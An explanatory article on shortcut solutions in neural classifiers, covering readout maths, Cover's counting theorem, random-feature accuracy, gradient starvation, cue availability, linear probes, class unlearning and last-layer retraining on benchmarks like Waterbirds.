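# Shortcut solutions in neural classifiers and what held-out-class tests show about learning

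## Classifiers, final layers and the question of what was learned

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "bird" for photographs. In most classifiers, a stack of layers turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer turns that list into one score per class. The network outputs the class with the highest score.

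Engineers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of new inputs that it puts in the right class. Accuracy depends on both the final layer and the layers before it, and the final layer can account for more of it than its size suggests. It can solve some tasks even when training has hardly changed the outputs it receives from the earlier layers. It can also pick a class by elimination, or suppress a class for which the earlier layers still carry ample evidence. A good or bad score on a class may therefore be weak evidence of what the rest of the network learned. Researchers have studied this problem by leaving a class out at some stage and measuring what the network then does with it.

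### From features to probabilities

The earlier layers turn an input x into a vector of activations h(x), which enters the final layer. These activations are the network's features. Many papers also use "features" for visible properties of an image, such as colour or texture, so it helps to distinguish the two senses.

The final layer, or readout, is the linear map z = Wh + b, where h is the vector of features. The matrix W has one row of weights for each class, and the vector b has one bias for each class. The logit z_k for class k is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in row W_k, plus the bias b_k. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe the whole task of a deep classifier as finding a representation that a linear layer can easily use.

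A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total: q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Suppose a small network has two features, and a photograph gives h = (2, 1). The table shows how a final layer with three classes processes these features.

| Class | Class row | Class bias | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
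|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| bird | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The bird logit, for instance, is −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 = 0. The network predicts "cat" with a probability of about two thirds.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. A class can therefore have the highest probability with a low logit if the other logits are lower. The bias has the same effect on every input's logits. Raising the bird bias from 1 to 4 makes the classifier label the same photograph a bird, with probability 0.665, although the photograph's features are unchanged.

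Some methods divide the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the general formula. T is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. At T = 5 the three probabilities in the example become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, but their order stays the same.

### How training changes the two parts

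Training starts from random weights and a set of labelled examples. For each example, a loss function measures how far the output probabilities are from the label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, −Σ_k p_k ln q_k, where p_k is the target probability of class k and q_k is the output probability. An ordinary label gives the right class a target of 1 and the others 0, so the loss reduces to minus the logarithm of the right class's output probability. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a bird.

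Gradient descent then computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Hinton and colleagues show that for softmax with cross-entropy, at temperature 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit z_k is q_k − p_k, the output minus the target. If the photograph shows a cat, the three differences are −0.335 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for bird. The update subtracts the step size times the difference times h from each class's row of weights, and the step size times the difference from its bias. With a step size of 0.1, one update of the final layer raises the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.733, even if the earlier layers don't change.

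The correction reaches the earlier layers through W. The derivative of the loss with respect to the features is the sum of the class rows, each weighted by its difference. For this photograph it is (−0.425, 0.335), so training pushes the first feature up and the second down. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for passing derivatives back through a network, then carries the correction to the layers below. In ordinary supervised training, the labels affect the features only through this derivative. Once the outputs match the targets, the differences are close to zero and the features nearly stop changing, whatever state they are in.

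### Shortcuts

Many different rules can produce a low loss. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the toy problem of telling stars from moons. They trained a three-layer fully connected network on images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network performed well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing on images without it. It classified the objects by position, whereas a person would have used their shape.

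A classifier can apply the position rule without detecting shapes. It only needs to add up the brightness in the top-right and bottom-left quarters of the image, subtract the brightness in the other two, and use the sign of the result to pick the class. A single linear layer on the raw pixels could do this.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that, besides position and shape, a classifier could use the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. An ordinary test set cannot distinguish these three rules, because researchers make it by splitting one collection of data at random, so any regularity in the training images, accidental or not, also appears in the test images. Distinguishing the rules requires data that differ systematically from the training data, called out-of-distribution data. For example, counting white pixels stops working if researchers randomise the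 sizes of the objects.

A shortcut is a solution that scores well on data like the training data but relies on something other than the intended rule, and so fails when conditions change. What counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what someone intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that people can differ about the intended solution. Nothing in the star and moon images marks shape as the right answer. The shortcut a network learns also depends on its architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and Geirhos and colleagues say this design would have prevented it from classifying by position.

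Shortcuts also occur in real applications. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had become very good at identifying the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and much of its remaining success came from the hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss function, since cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Here again, "output minus target" vanishes as the outputs approach their targets. They advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result just as well, adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for research on animals.

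### Decodable, learned, used

"The network understands this class" runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

Information about a class is decodable if a separate classifier can recover it from the features. To test this, experimenters usually fit a linear probe. They freeze the network, run labelled inputs through it, and fit a new linear classifier, of the same form as the final layer, to the resulting features. Alain and Bengio note that no layer can add information about the input, so a decoder of unlimited power would always do at least as well on the raw pixels as on the features. A linear probe instead measures whether the information is in a form that a final layer could use.

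A network has learned information if training put it there. A probe's score alone cannot establish this, because a network with random weights already preserves much of its input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies that found this for language models and recommended comparing a probe's score with one from random features. An untrained baseline repeats the measurement on the network with its random initial weights, and a higher score after training suggests that training of some kind contributed. A retrained baseline repeats the measurement on a network trained from scratch without the class in question, which shows how much of the score training on the other classes can account for.

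A network uses information in its features if altering that information would alter the network's output. Belinkov identifies a main limitation of probes, which is that they are trained separately from the network, so a probe's success does not show what the network relies on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that sentence models can encode linguistic properties even when the task does not require them. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the difference between available information and causal use as well established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing how networks work internally, accepts probes as evidence that information is present but lists "the model uses it" among the conclusions they cannot support.

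A feature can be decoded from a network that never learned it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used a layer of an image network with random weights to identify which of 23 letters a picture showed, and were right more than 60 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 4.3 per cent. A network can also have learned something that its outputs do not use. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers unlearn one class by training them on random labels for it. The networks' own outputs never got that class right, yet a probe still recognised 92 per cent of its test images, against 77 per cent for networks trained without the class.

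The second example depends on its baseline. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the evidence that something survived from the original training on the class is the 15-point gap between the two probe scores. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the order was reversed. The probe scored 79 per cent after unlearning and 85 per cent on the network that had never trained on the class, so the high score after unlearning is not evidence that anything survived.

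Information may be decodable from a network's features, put there by training, or used by the final layer, but these three claims do not form a sequence in which each implies the one before it. A final layer trained on random features uses information that training did not put into them. Use by the final layer does imply that the information is decodable, because a final layer that classifies correctly is itself a linear classifier on the features.

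### Four ways to leave a class out

A held-out class is one whose examples are left out of the training stage being tested. The stage and the model being trained both matter a great deal, and each experiment follows one of four designs.

One held-out-class test removes a class's training examples but keeps its output unit. For example, an experimenter might train a digit classifier with ten outputs on only nine of the digits. The missing digit's row of final-layer weights and its bias still enter every softmax, so training changes them even though no example of that digit appears. The experimenter then presents the missing digit and counts how often the network classifies it correctly.

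Test (b) comes from distillation, in which one network, the student, trains to imitate another, the teacher. The student trains on a set of inputs called the transfer set. Its labels are the teacher's full output probabilities, or soft targets, usually computed at a high temperature. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a transfer set of handwritten digits, although the teacher had trained on 3s. The student's only information about 3s came from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. It still recognised nearly all 3s after the experimenters corrected a single class bias.

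In test (c), the experimenter excludes the class from all of the network's training, and the network need not have an output unit for it. The experimenter then freezes the network and fits a linear probe, this time with labelled examples of the missing class. A probe need not use the labels the network was trained on, as Alain and Bengio observe, so the same features can be used for classes outside the original task.

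In test (d), the network first learns the class, and an unlearning method then removes it. Reasons for unlearning include privacy rules, copyright, and harmful or faulty training data. The usual measure is forget accuracy, the network's accuracy on the removed class, which should fall to about zero without much loss of accuracy on the remaining classes. Gao and colleagues say that retraining from scratch without the class is the accepted gold standard but takes too much computation for large models or frequent requests, which is why approximate methods exist.

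Recent work on unlearning also tests networks with a linear probe on their frozen features. *SCOPE* (2026) calls this the standard check on deletion in "source-free" unlearning, where the method has no access to the original training data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports the probe's accuracy for each removed class alongside the unlearned network's own performance.

| Test | Where examples of the class occur | Which readout gets the score | What the result is usually taken to show |
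|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Output unit without examples | Nowhere in training | The network's own | Failure: the network learned nothing about the class |
| (b) Class absent from the transfer set | In the teacher's training | The student's own | Success: soft targets carry knowledge of a class to a student that has no examples of it |
| (c) Class absent from training, then a probe | In the probe's training only | A new linear probe | Success: the network learned general features that extend to new classes |
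| (d) Class learned, then removed | In the network's first training | The network's own, sometimes also a probe | Failure: the network has forgotten the class |

An accuracy of zero is the expected outcome of test (a) and the goal of test (d). No example of the class ever shaped the features in test (a), whereas in test (d) such examples shaped them over a full course of training, so two networks with zero accuracy on the class can have very different features.

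## How a linear final layer can solve a task on untrained features

A final layer can classify inputs using features that training has never changed. If an engineer leaves every earlier layer of a network at its random initial weights and trains only the final layer, the network's performance depends mainly on how many features it has for each training example and how the classes are arranged in the input space.

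### Cover's counting theorem

In a task with two classes, the readout has to put the feature vectors of one class on one side of a boundary and those of the other class on the other side. The boundary is a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. There are 2^N ways to give N examples one of two labels each. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

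C(N, d) = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N − 1, k)

Here N is the number of examples and d is the number of features, and so also the number of adjustable weights. The binomial coefficient binom(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of N − 1, and it is zero if k is larger than N − 1. A labelling is separable if some weight vector w makes w·h positive for every example of one class and negative for every example of the other. This rule has no bias. Adding one raises d by one, because a bias works like a weight on an extra feature that always equals 1.

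The formula holds for points in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of the feature vectors are linearly independent. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* that there are otherwise fewer separable labellings, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) adds that their exact number is harder to find. For example, a linear rule with a bias can produce all eight labellings of three points in a plane if they form a triangle, but only six if they lie in a row, because no line can separate the middle point from the outer two.

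The formula is easiest to derive in the space of weight vectors. Each example cuts this space in half, with the vectors on one side labelling it positive and those on the other labelling it negative. N examples make N cuts, and each region between the cuts corresponds to one separable labelling. With two weights, the cuts are lines through the origin of a plane, and N lines make 2N regions. With d weights, the existing N cuts divide a new cut into C(N, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. This gives C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and applying the rule repeatedly leads to Cover's formula. Cover and Efron credit Steiner with a proof for two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli with the general case.

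If N ≤ d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient from k = 0 to N − 1. These add up to 2^(N−1), and doubling gives 2^N, so every labelling is separable. With three examples and three features, the count is 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8. A readout with at least as many features as examples can therefore fit any labels, even random ones.

If the number of examples N is twice the number of features d, exactly half of the labellings are separable. The binomial coefficients for N − 1 = 2d − 1 are symmetric, so the first d of them add up to half of 2^(2d−1). The number of separable labellings is twice that sum, or 2^(2d−1), which is half of the 2^(2d) possible labellings. With three features and six examples, the count is 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 out of 64.

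The share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate drops more sharply around N = 2d as d grows. With 100 weights, the share is more than 99.99 per cent for 150 points but less than 0.1 per cent for 250. Cover therefore puts the capacity of a linear rule at two random patterns per adjustable weight.

### Why separating the training points is not enough

The count covers only the examples the readout was fitted to. Cover also considered how separable labellings extend to a new point. He calls the point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training examples puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. This happens exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through that point leaves one fewer free weight, so C(N, d − 1) of the C(N, d) separable labellings leave the new point ambiguous.

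The table applies both formulas to a rule with 100 weights. The last column treats all separable labellings as equally likely.

| Training points | Labellings that are separable | Separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | almost all |
| 150 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 200 | 50% | 89% |
| 400 | practically none | 33% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 11% |

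When there are so few training points that the readout can fit almost any labels, a successful fit provides almost no evidence about the next point's label. More data make the prediction for that point less ambiguous, but if the labels are random, even an unambiguous prediction is right only half the time, because the new point's label is unrelated to the others.

Real labels are not random, and examples of one class tend to lie close together. Cover explicitly set aside this "bunching according to category", as well as the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both can help a readout on random features classify new data.

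### What a random layer adds

A random layer helps only if it is nonlinear. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, leaves linear separability unchanged as long as it sends different inputs to different outputs. Any gain has to come from the activation function that follows, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

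Suppose the points (0,0) and (1,1) belong to one class and (0,1) and (1,0) to the other. No line separates the two classes. Let two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first class gets the features (0,0) and (2,1), and both points of the second class get (1,0). The first feature minus twice the second is 0 for the first class and 1 for the second, so a linear readout of these features solves the task.

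The weights in this example were chosen by hand, but random weights also work if there are enough of them. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves this for a single random ReLU layer. The theorem covers any two bounded sets of inputs, even infinite ones, as long as every point of one set is at least some distance δ from every point of the other.

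The proof treats each hidden unit as a random hyperplane in the input space. The unit outputs zero on one side of the plane and a number proportional to the distance from the plane on the other. Ghosal and colleagues order the points of a finite set by their distance from the origin. Each point needs a unit that is active on it but outputs zero for every point of the other class that lies no farther out. Such a plane exists because those points all lie in a ball with the chosen point on its surface, and a plane can cut off the part of the surface next to that point. An algorithm can then set the readout's weights one by one, from the innermost point outwards. Each new weight corrects the score of its own point without changing the scores of the opposite-class points already handled.

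If each random unit has a chance of at least p of suiting a given point, the chance that none of n units suits it is at most e^(−pn). For N points, a layer of width n ≥ ln(N/η)/p keeps the total chance of failure at or below η. The required width therefore grows only with the logarithm of N, but in the first version of the theorem p shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For 1,000 points in a ten-dimensional ball of radius 1, with the classes 0.5 apart and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the bound is about 10^18 units. A second version replaces the number of dimensions with a measure of how spread out the data are.

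The theorem also guarantees only a tiny margin, meaning the distance from the separating hyperplane to the nearest feature vector. For just ten points in the same ball, the guaranteed margin is below 10^−28. So the theorem shows that a separating readout exists, but not why much narrower networks work well in practice.

Clustering also helps explain how a linear layer can separate classes using random features. For infinite sets, Ghosal and colleagues cover the classes with small balls. Compact classes that lie far apart need few balls, and the guaranteed margin grows quickly as the number of balls falls. Random ReLU layers also roughly preserve distances, which Ghosal and colleagues call key to their analysis. If a new handwritten 7 closely resembles some 7s in the training set, its random features will resemble theirs too, and a readout with moderate weights will give it similar logits.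 The same property is a handicap if the classes do not cluster. Two photographs of cats can differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and a random layer largely preserves those differences.

### Accuracy on digits and on photographs

Researchers call this kind of classifier an "extreme learning machine". Its hidden layer is usually very wide and has random, fixed weights. Least squares sets the readout's weights by minimising the squared difference between the outputs and targets of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, which helps similar inputs produce similar outputs.

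The method works well on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. McDonnell, Tissera and colleagues (2014), in *Fast, simple and accurate handwritten digit classification*, compiled results from their own and earlier work. A network with 1,000 random hidden units misclassified 6.05 per cent of the test digits, against 4.5 per cent for a trained network of the same size. With 7,840 random units, the error fell to 2.75 per cent. When McDonnell and colleagues restricted each unit to a random rectangular patch of the image, 15,000 units gave an average error of 1.48 per cent. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with trained features, had an error of 0.95 per cent, and the best trained network in the comparison reached 0.39 per cent.

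Some of their other networks got below 1 per cent error, but these set the hidden weights from the training images, for example from the difference between two images of different classes. The features in these networks were therefore not purely random, even though gradient descent had not trained them.

The network with 15,000 units classified more than 98 per cent of new digits correctly. MNIST has four training images per unit, twice the capacity for random labels under Cover's theorem, so a hyperplane would almost never separate a random two-way labelling of the images. Spare capacity therefore cannot explain the network's accuracy. The digits must already be arranged so that a linear rule on random features can classify most of them correctly.

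When McDonnell and colleagues trained the hidden weights of their networks with ten rounds of backpropagation, accuracy improved clearly for small hidden layers but hardly at all for layers of 12,800 units. The early case for deep networks rested heavily on MNIST, and McDonnell and colleagues conclude that if a network without a hierarchy of features can match the accuracy of one that has it, that accuracy is no evidence that the hierarchy was necessary.

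CIFAR-10, a photograph dataset with 50,000 training images, is harder. *Learning in the Machine* (2016) compared nine learning algorithms on it, using the same convolutional architecture. Training only the top layer gave a test accuracy of 47.9 per cent, and ordinary backpropagation through all layers gave 83.4 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the random features were useful, but training the earlier layers added more than 35 points.

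*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports much higher figures for random filters, using the best architecture found for each number of layers. The gap between random and learned filters grew with depth, from less than 2 points with one layer to more than 14 with three. These networks also had a trainable scale and bias in each layer, so training changed more than the readout. The table lists the direct comparisons.

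| Images | Network | Accuracy with random hidden weights | Accuracy with trained hidden weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One layer of 1,000 units | 93.95% | 95.5% | McDonnell and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, only the top layer trained | 47.9% | 83.4% | *Learning in the Machine* |
| CIFAR-10 | One convolutional layer, scale and bias trained | 66.5% | 68.1% | *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* |
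| CIFAR-10 | Two such layers | 74.6% | 83.3% | the same |
| CIFAR-10 | Three such layers | 74.8% | 89.3% | the same |

Published accuracies for "random" networks should be read with care, because researchers may have trained more than the final layer. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) trained only the final layer of two standard architectures, ResNet18 and DenseNet40, and got lower accuracies on CIFAR-10 than the 53.2 and 74.8 per cent reported in earlier work. It suggests that the earlier researchers had probably trained other parameters as well.

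The difference between fitting and generalising also shows up on CIFAR-10. In *Enhanced Image Classification With a Fast-Learning Shallow Convolutional Neural Network*, McDonnell and Vladusich (2015) trained only the output layer of a network with 40,000 hidden units. Its test error was 24.14 per cent, against 9.78 per cent for the best comparable trained network, and its accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher on the training images than on the test images. With only 1.25 training images per hidden unit, the output layer was well below Cover's capacity and could have fitted almost any labels if the features were in general position. The network's first filters came from another network trained on ImageNet, but untrained filters did only about 1 per cent worse.

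High accuracy on MNIST is weak evidence that training produced useful features, because a wide random layer would have done nearly as well. The 35-point gain on CIFAR-10 is much better evidence, because the architecture was the same with and without trained features. A probe's score is also weak evidence unless it is compared with the score of a probe on an untrained network.

### Classification by elimination

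A readout can also classify correctly when one of its classes has no feature that detects it. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same if the last class's logit is subtracted from all of them. The last class then has a logit of 0 for every input, and the other logits determine all the probabilities. A classifier with K classes therefore needs only K − 1 scores, or one score for two classes.

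One constructed example is a network that sorts images into circles (class A), squares (class B) and triangles (class C). It has two features: h₁ is 1 if the image contains a circle and 0 otherwise, and h₂ does the same for squares. The logits are 10h₁ for A, 10h₂ for B and a constant 5 for C.

| Image | Features (h₁, h₂) | Logits (A, B, C) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
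|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | (1, 0) | (10, 0, 5) | 99.3% | under 0.01% | 0.7% |
| Square | (0, 1) | (0, 10, 5) | under 0.01% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Triangle | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Star | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

For the triangle, the exponentials of the logits are 1, 1 and 148.4, so the probability of C is 148.4 / 150.4, or about 98.7 per cent. The network would have perfect accuracy on an ordinary test set of circles, squares and triangles, although no feature detects triangles. It also labels a star a triangle with the same confidence, and would do so for a blank image or any other image that lacks both features.

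Further training changes this network little. The loss on a triangle is only 0.013. The derivative of the loss with respect to each of the two features is about 0.07, so training only lowers the circle and square features further on triangles. The row for C contains only zeros, so no gradient passes through it to the earlier layers to help create a triangle feature. Triangles don't change that row either, because its update is proportional to the features, which are both zero on a triangle.

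A class's weight row alone is not enough to tell whether the network identifies that class by elimination. Subtracting 10h₁ + 10h₂ from every logit gives −10h₂ for A, −10h₁ for B and 5 − 10h₁ − 10h₂ for C. This leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but C now has negative weights on both features. Those weights lower C's logit for circles and squares, but the network still cannot tell a triangle from a star. Ruling out elimination requires checking whether any of the features respond to triangles in particular.

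Elimination also does not depend on the softmax. A least-squares readout could use the outputs h₁, h₂ and 1 − h₁ − h₂, which match the targets exactly for all three shapes. The third output is also 1 for a star.

A real network has many more than two features, and some of them will probably differ between triangles and stars even at random initial weights. The readout could give weight to those features, so elimination is only one possible solution. The example proves that elimination can produce perfect accuracy, but it does not show how often trained networks rely on it, or which features a trained readout uses when several would work. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 accuracies do not show this either, because every test image belonged to a class the readout had trained on. To detect elimination, an experimenter would have to show the network objects from outside all of its classes, check whether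 they end up in the same class, and compare their features with those of genuine members.

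## Which features the readout comes to rely on

When several features could separate the training classes, gradient descent favours those that are large, frequent or easy to compute. Once these have made the loss small, it can almost stop learning the others. The same applies to cues, which are properties of the input, such as colour or shape, that help to predict the label. A classifier can base nearly all its decisions on one cue even if another would predict the label as well or better.

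### Gradient starvation

With two classes and a single logit z, the probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a label y of 0 or 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on feature h_j is (p − y)h_j, by the "output minus target" rule. The factor p − y is the same for every weight, so a feature that brings p close to y also shrinks the updates to the weights on all the other features.

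Suppose every image of class 1 gives the features (3, 1) and every image of class 0 gives (−3, −1). Either feature alone would classify every image correctly. Both weights start at zero, and the model has no bias. Each update changes the large feature's weight three times as much as the small feature's. The large feature is also three times as large as the small one, so it contributes nine times as much to the logit. The table compares this model with one that has only the small feature, using a step size of 0.01.

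| Steps | Gap between p and y, both features | Weight on the small feature, both features | Gap between p and y, small feature only | Weight on the small feature, small feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 4.57 |

After 1,000 steps, the small feature's weight is 2.18 if the model trains on that feature alone, but only 0.46 if it trains on both features. With both, the weight would need more than 28 billion steps to reach 2.18. The model can therefore misclassify an image when the two features point to different classes. For example, if a new image of class 1 has a large feature of −3 and a small feature of 1, the model trained on both features for 1,000 steps gives class 0 a probability of 97 per cent.

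In a deep network, the earlier layers also get little further pressure to compute a second feature once the first one fits the labels.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a version of this effect that depends on frequency. If one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some, the frequent one slows the learning of the rare one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined the term more generally, saying that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the network's response to j at the end of training. They proved that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their weights. In this theory, a "feature" is a direction in the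 network's weight space and may mix several visible cues.

Their simplest experiment trained a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though this put the boundary very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

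Pezeshki and colleagues also tested a remedy, a penalty on the squared logits, by training networks to separate coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but in only 10 per cent of the test images. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7 per cent, and the penalty raised it to 68.4 per cent. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0 per cent. The penalised network had still learned the colour cue, because it did as badly as the ordinary network when colour was the only cue left in the image. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh them. The penalty can therefore change which cue decides the output, but these figures probably overstate its benefit in practice, because the experimenters tuned it with access to the test conditions.

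Gradient starvation is not always harmful. If the strong cue also holds on new data, ignoring weaker cues can prevent overfitting.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties that can make a cue strong. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label. Availability covers whatever makes a network more likely to use the cue than its predictivity would justify, such as how easily the network can extract it.

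The experimenters built each input in their datasets from two numbers, a core cue and a shortcut cue. They drew each number from a bell curve centred on a positive value for one class and a negative value for the other. A cue's predictivity, the probability that its sign matches the class, was 0.9 for the core cue and usually lower for the shortcut. To make the input, they multiplied each number by a scaling factor and by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, then added the two results. A larger scaling factor made a cue more available without making it more predictive.

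The two cues were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as the difference between two scores:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance was measured by testing a classifier on a grid of 900 points that covered all combinations of the two cues. The score compares how closely the classifier's decisions follow the sign of the shortcut with how closely they follow the sign of the core cue. It ranges from −1 for a classifier that uses only the core cue to 1 for one that uses only the shortcut.

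When the shortcut was available enough, deep networks relied on it more than on the core cue, even though the shortcut was less predictive. This bias grew with depth. It was close to zero in networks with linear hidden units, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

The result for linear networks is not very surprising, because Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error and used linear discriminant analysis as the optimal classifier. For two equally common classes, least-squares regression on the labels gives the same boundary as linear discriminant analysis, so a fully trained linear network should match it. The network can cancel the scaling by giving the enlarged cue a smaller weight. The logistic model in the earlier example did not do this because its two features never disagreed during training, so no errors remained to correct the balance.

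A theoretical analysis of networks with one hidden layer agrees with these experiments. Linear networks show no availability bias, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of scaling factor and distance between class averages. If two cues are equally predictive, the ReLU network therefore always relies more on the more available one. The analysis assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered classes, and it uses a quadratic approximation of the exact ReLU formula. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

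The same pattern occurred in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, was biased towards the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto landscapes, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks more accurate on images where the bird and background indicated different classes. This may help explain why classifiers so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of the image than the object.

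### What is decodable before and after training

A readout can use only the information in its features, so it matters whether training preserves cues that the task does not require. Hermann and Lampinen tested this in 2020 with images that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. They trained networks to classify the images by one of these properties, then fitted linear probes for all three. The target property was easier to decode from trained networks than from untrained ones, unless the probe's score was already near its maximum before training. The other two properties were harder to decode after training, but probe accuracy for them stayed above chance.

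In another experiment, two properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was more decodable than texture. The three properties ranked in the same order in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less decodable of the two became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. An untrained baseline can therefore help predict which of several cues a network will use.

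Hermann and Lampinen also trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros that contained two cues to the label, one easy to extract and the other harder but more reliable. A single linear layer could extract the easy cue from one half of the string, but the hard cue in the other half required an XOR calculation, which no linear layer can perform. The hard cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched only 80 per cent of the time.

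Probes could reliably decode the hard cue only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. A new final layer could not have made that network use the more reliable cue, because the earlier layers had not computed it in a usable form.

### Whether the shortcut sits in the final layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued that such losses are uncommon in practice. They thought networks usually learn the intended cue well enough, but the final layer gives too much weight to the shortcut.

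One of the main tests was Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in about 95 per cent of the training images. Bird type and background define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A classifier that relies on the background has low worst-group accuracy, even if its average accuracy is high.

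Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network in the ordinary way and then discards its final layer. It keeps the features fixed and uses logistic regression to fit a new final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The researchers compared the network before and after this change on two image tasks and two language tasks.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
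|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it weights the groups by their share of the training data, where the shortcut is usually right.

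A network trained only on Waterbirds images that showed each bird against its usual background had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 per cent on the ordinary test images. That figure rose to 94 per cent when a plain grey background replaced the landscapes. The network could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode that information.

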